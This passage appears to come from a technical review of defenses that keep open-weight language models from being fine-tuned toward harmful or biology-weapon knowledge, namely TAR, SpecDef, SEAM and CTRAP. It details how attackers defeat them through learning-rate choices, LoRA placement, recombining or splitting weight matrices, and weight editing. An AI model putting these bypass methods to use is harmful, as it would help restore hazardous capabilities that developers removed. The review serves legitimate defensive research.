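The same biology attack defeated every earlier defense in the comparison once researchers varied the learning rate. The attack trained models on 1,020 WMDP questions, and 255 others served as the test. Breaking TAR took between 66 and 126 steps on average at every rate but the lowest. The strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* had withstood 10,000 steps of training on biology papers, but at the highest rate this attack raised its test score from 41 to 62 percent in about 126 steps. An undefended Llama 3 8B scored only 51 percent on the test questions before training, so scores above 60 percent probably reflect practice with this kind of question as well as recovered knowledge.

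None of the earlier defenses had unusually large singular values, so TAR's unstable first steps must have another cause.

Even when SpecDef works, it blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to release weights.

### The same layer with an adapter

The theorem is about curvature over all the weights, but LoRA trains different variables. For a single linear layer with input $x$, target $y$ and loss $\tfrac12\lVert Wx-y\rVert^2$, the largest curvature when the attacker trains $W$ is $\lVert x\rVert^2$, so the learning rate must stay below $2/\lVert x\rVert^2$.

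With an adapter, the output is $Wx + sBAx$, where $W$ is constant and training changes $A$ and $B$. If $A$ stays fixed, the largest curvature with respect to $B$ is $s^2\lVert Ax\rVert^2$. With the usual random initialization, this averages $s^2r/(3n)$ times the curvature for $W$. For the adapters in the TAR tests (rank 16, scale 2) on a matrix with 4,096 inputs, the factor is 0.005, so the largest stable learning rate for $B$ is about 190 times that for $W$. Once $B$ has grown, there is also curvature with respect to $A$, which depends on $B$. A limit on step size for $W` therefore does not carry over to $A$ and $B$.

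SpecDef's defended layer computes $KDx$, where $D$ contains the multiplier $\alpha$. The largest singular value of $K$ is one because $K$ leaves most directions unchanged. For adapters, the table gives the curvature with respect to $B$ at the start of training.

| What the attacker trains | Change in the output | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| All of $K$ | $\Delta K\,Dx$ | $\lVert Dx\rVert^2$ |
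| Adapter on $K$ | $sBADx$ | $s^2\lVert ADx\rVert^2$ |
| All of $D$ | $K\,\Delta D\,x$ | $\lVert x\rVert^2$ |
| Adapter on $D$ | $sKBAx$ | $s^2\lVert Ax\rVert^2$ |

In this example, the multiplier raises the curvature only if the attacker trains $K$, which receives the enlarged signal $Dx$. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, the curvature can grow by a factor of up to $10^8$. Full fine-tuning normally trains every matrix, including $K$, but LoRA is often applied to only some of them.

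If the adapters are only on other layers, the two defended matrices stay frozen and their product is still $W$. The loss is then the same function of $A$ and $B$ as in the undefended model, so training proceeds as it would without SpecDef, apart from rounding errors. Full fine-tuning with $K$ frozen would also avoid the inflated curvature in this example, so the protection depends more on which matrices the attacker trains than on the rank of the update. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can get around the defense even more simply by multiplying the two matrices back together.

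### LoRA runs on text and image models

The paper also tests SpecDef against LoRA. On gpt-oss-20b, the attack used rank-8 adapters on feed-forward matrices in three layers. Without a defense, the share of harmful answers passed 60 percent after 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000 in five layers, every run collapsed within ten steps. A multiplier of 1,000 did not prevent the attack. At the lowest learning rate, the runs stopped after an average of 16 steps with 67 percent of answers harmful, though at least one run had collapsed.

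LoRA can therefore trigger the instability. These runs don't show that every LoRA attack would, since it is unclear from the description whether any adapters were applied to the compensating matrices. Altering a single layer was not enough to defend against LoRA, and it also gave weak protection against full fine-tuning.

The learning rates tested leave another gap. The lowest rate in the LoRA runs was 100 times the lowest in the full-parameter runs, but LoRA's best rate is typically only about ten times the best rate for full-parameter training. Experiments on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, suggest that LoRA attacks with lower learning rates could matter. Rosati and colleagues took a version that could no longer imitate Van Gogh, applied SpecDef to 48 attention matrices, and used LoRA to restore the style. The table shows the percentage by which the defense reduced the images' resemblance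 to Van Gogh references, compared with images from an undefended model after an attack. Zero means no protection, and at 77 the images were entirely black.

| LoRA learning rate | $\alpha = 10^4$ | $\alpha = 10^5$ | $\alpha = 10^6$ | $\alpha = 10^9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44 | 44 | 77 | 77 |
| 1/10 | 33 | 40 | 77 | 77 |
| 1/100 | −8 | 34 | 50 | 77 |
| 1/1,000 | −9 | −2 | 39 | 77 |

In an image generator, lowering the learning rate a hundredfold removed the protection at a multiplier of 10,000, the level that stopped every LoRA run on gpt-oss-20b. The developer can respond with a larger multiplier, and at one billion, no tested learning rate removed the protection. Image generators differ from language models in many ways, so the exact thresholds may not carry over.

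### What undoing it costs

Even a very large multiplier does not stop an attacker who knows how the defense works. Under common assumptions about the network and its data, Rosati and colleagues prove that only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. They also prove that an attacker can undo any such increase by making the model larger. If the largest singular value in $n$ matrices is $M$, at most $(k-1)n$ extra linear layers bring it down to

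$$M^{1/k}.$$

Splitting the multiplier across $k$ matrices enlarges the model in proportion to $k$, but the $k$ an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier. In tests on one altered layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the attack worked again whenever the multiplier per matrix was about 316 or less, and failed when it was 1,000 or more. When a multiplier of a billion was split across four matrices, or about 178 in each, the attack recovered the biology score in 30 steps.

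Undoing the defense takes more memory when the developer alters every layer. SpecDef roughly doubled the size of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. To undo the defense, the attacker had to make the defended model about four times larger at a multiplier of 100,000 and ten times larger at ten million. The extra memory should be less of a problem for LoRA if the attacker can leave the added weights frozen.

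Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of training cannot secure open weights against a capable attacker. They still think it could help prevent accidental loss of safeguards, where nobody is trying to get around the defense. For that purpose, a future version would have to block harmful training while allowing other training.

### SEAM: harmful training that ruins the model

SEAM aims for this kind of selectivity. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train a model so that learning harmful answers damages its general ability. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary instructions. SEAM minimizes

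$$L_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha L_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\,\frac{g_h\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}.$$

The last term is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and minimizing it pushes them in opposite directions. An attacker's step $-\eta g_h$ changes the loss on ordinary instructions by about $-\eta\,g_h\cdot g_b$, so the loss rises when the gradients oppose each other. The unlearning term makes harmful answers less likely, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The refusal term trains the model to decline harmful requests and keeps it stable. The program compares gradients at slightly shifted weights to avoid computing second derivatives.

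For plain gradient descent, the trap should also affect LoRA. Consider one weight matrix with harmful gradient $G_h$ and ordinary gradient $G_b$. After LoRA's first step, the loss on ordinary instructions changes by

$$-\eta s^2\,\langle G_hA^\top,\,G_bA^\top\rangle,$$

where the brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. Averaged over random starting matrices $A$, this is $s^2r/(3n)$ times the change from full fine-tuning. The same factor shrinks the attacker's progress on harmful answers. LoRA should therefore pay about the same price in general ability for each unit of harmful learning, but it may need more steps or a higher learning rate to get as far. The argument is weaker for adapters that cover only a few matrices, because SEAM opposes the gradients of the model as a whole.

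Wang and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B with both full-parameter and LoRA fine-tuning. The harmfulness score is the average probability, according to a classifier, that an answer is harmful. Ability is the average score on four multiple-choice tests, on which a collapsed model scores about 25. All scores are percentages, and the LoRA rows show the range over two attacks.

| Attack | Harmfulness, ordinary | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, ordinary | Ability, SEAM |
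|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| Full, lowest rate | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| Full, 2.5 times that rate | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| Full, 5 times that rate | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| LoRA, two modules per layer | not reported | 5.1–6.4 | not reported | 47.7–48.6 |
| LoRA, all seven modules | not reported | 7.6–8.6 | not reported | 43.6–45.3 |

Full fine-tuning either left the SEAM model harmless or destroyed its abilities. After the LoRA attacks, the model kept most of its abilities and stayed nearly as safe as before. Without results from the same LoRA attacks on the ordinary model, we can't tell how much of that safety is due to SEAM and how much to weak attacks. In 2023, Qi and colleagues searched for the most harmful LoRA settings for the ordinary Llama 2, but Wang and colleagues do not report a similar search for the SEAM model.

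The slow full-parameter attacks are better evidence, and they suggest that short steps alone do not defeat SEAM. This matters because LoRA may have beaten TAR by taking short early steps. Wang and colleagues lowered the learning rate to as little as a twentieth of the lowest in the table and trained for up to 50,000 steps. Harmfulness never exceeded 9.9 percent, and the longest runs destroyed the model.

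SEAM also left the model trainable for harmless purposes. After ordinary fine-tuning, the defended model scored 94.4 percent on classifying movie reviews and 17.3 percent on school mathematics, while the undefended model scored 94.0 and 18.8 percent.

SEAM worked less well on other models. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 percent while its ability stays above 30 percent. By that standard, full fine-tuning compromised SEAM versions of a 3B Llama 3 model (17.5 percent harmfulness, 40.4 percent ability) and an 8B one (12.6 and 35.5 percent). SEAM still reduced harmfulness substantially, since undefended versions reached about 78 percent at the same learning rates.

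A defense that destroys the model during harmful fine-tuning also sets the attacker back by only one training run. Wang and colleagues could not repair a collapsed model even with 50 passes through 10,000 examples, but an attacker can start again from the original download.

SEAM's trap works only against gradient-based training. When Wang and colleagues edited refusal out of the weights, the attack success rate was 98 percent with SEAM and 99 percent without it. Further training on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36 percent. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) also bypassed SEAM and TAR without training, though TAR was harder to bypass.

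*CTRAP* (2025) describes a similar trap. The defender simulates a harmful training step, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. An attacker who keeps reversing the safety training should then end up with a useless model.

### How long the delay lasts

*A Few Steps Further* compares 15 defenses. It calls defenses "anchoring" if they try to keep the model from learning harmful behavior, as Vaccine, RepNoise and TAR do, and "self-destruction" if they try to make that learning damage the model. The study tested six defenses on four models. When the same harmful fine-tuning continued, harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs, so most of these defenses delay an attack without preventing it.

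The delay can be short. *INSEP* (2026) tests several defenses, including Booster, on a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, every defended model scored within 0.07 of the undefended one on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

On a small model, making an attacker train for more steps adds little cost, whether the attacker uses LoRA or full fine-tuning. If a defense made Volkov's LoRA attack on Llama 3 8B take ten times as many steps, the run would last 50 minutes instead of five and cost less than five dollars. Full fine-tuning takes only somewhat longer per step, so the same delay would add hours at most. At a trillion parameters, a tenfold increase in steps would add substantial expense to full fine-tuning, but LoRA would still be cheaper.
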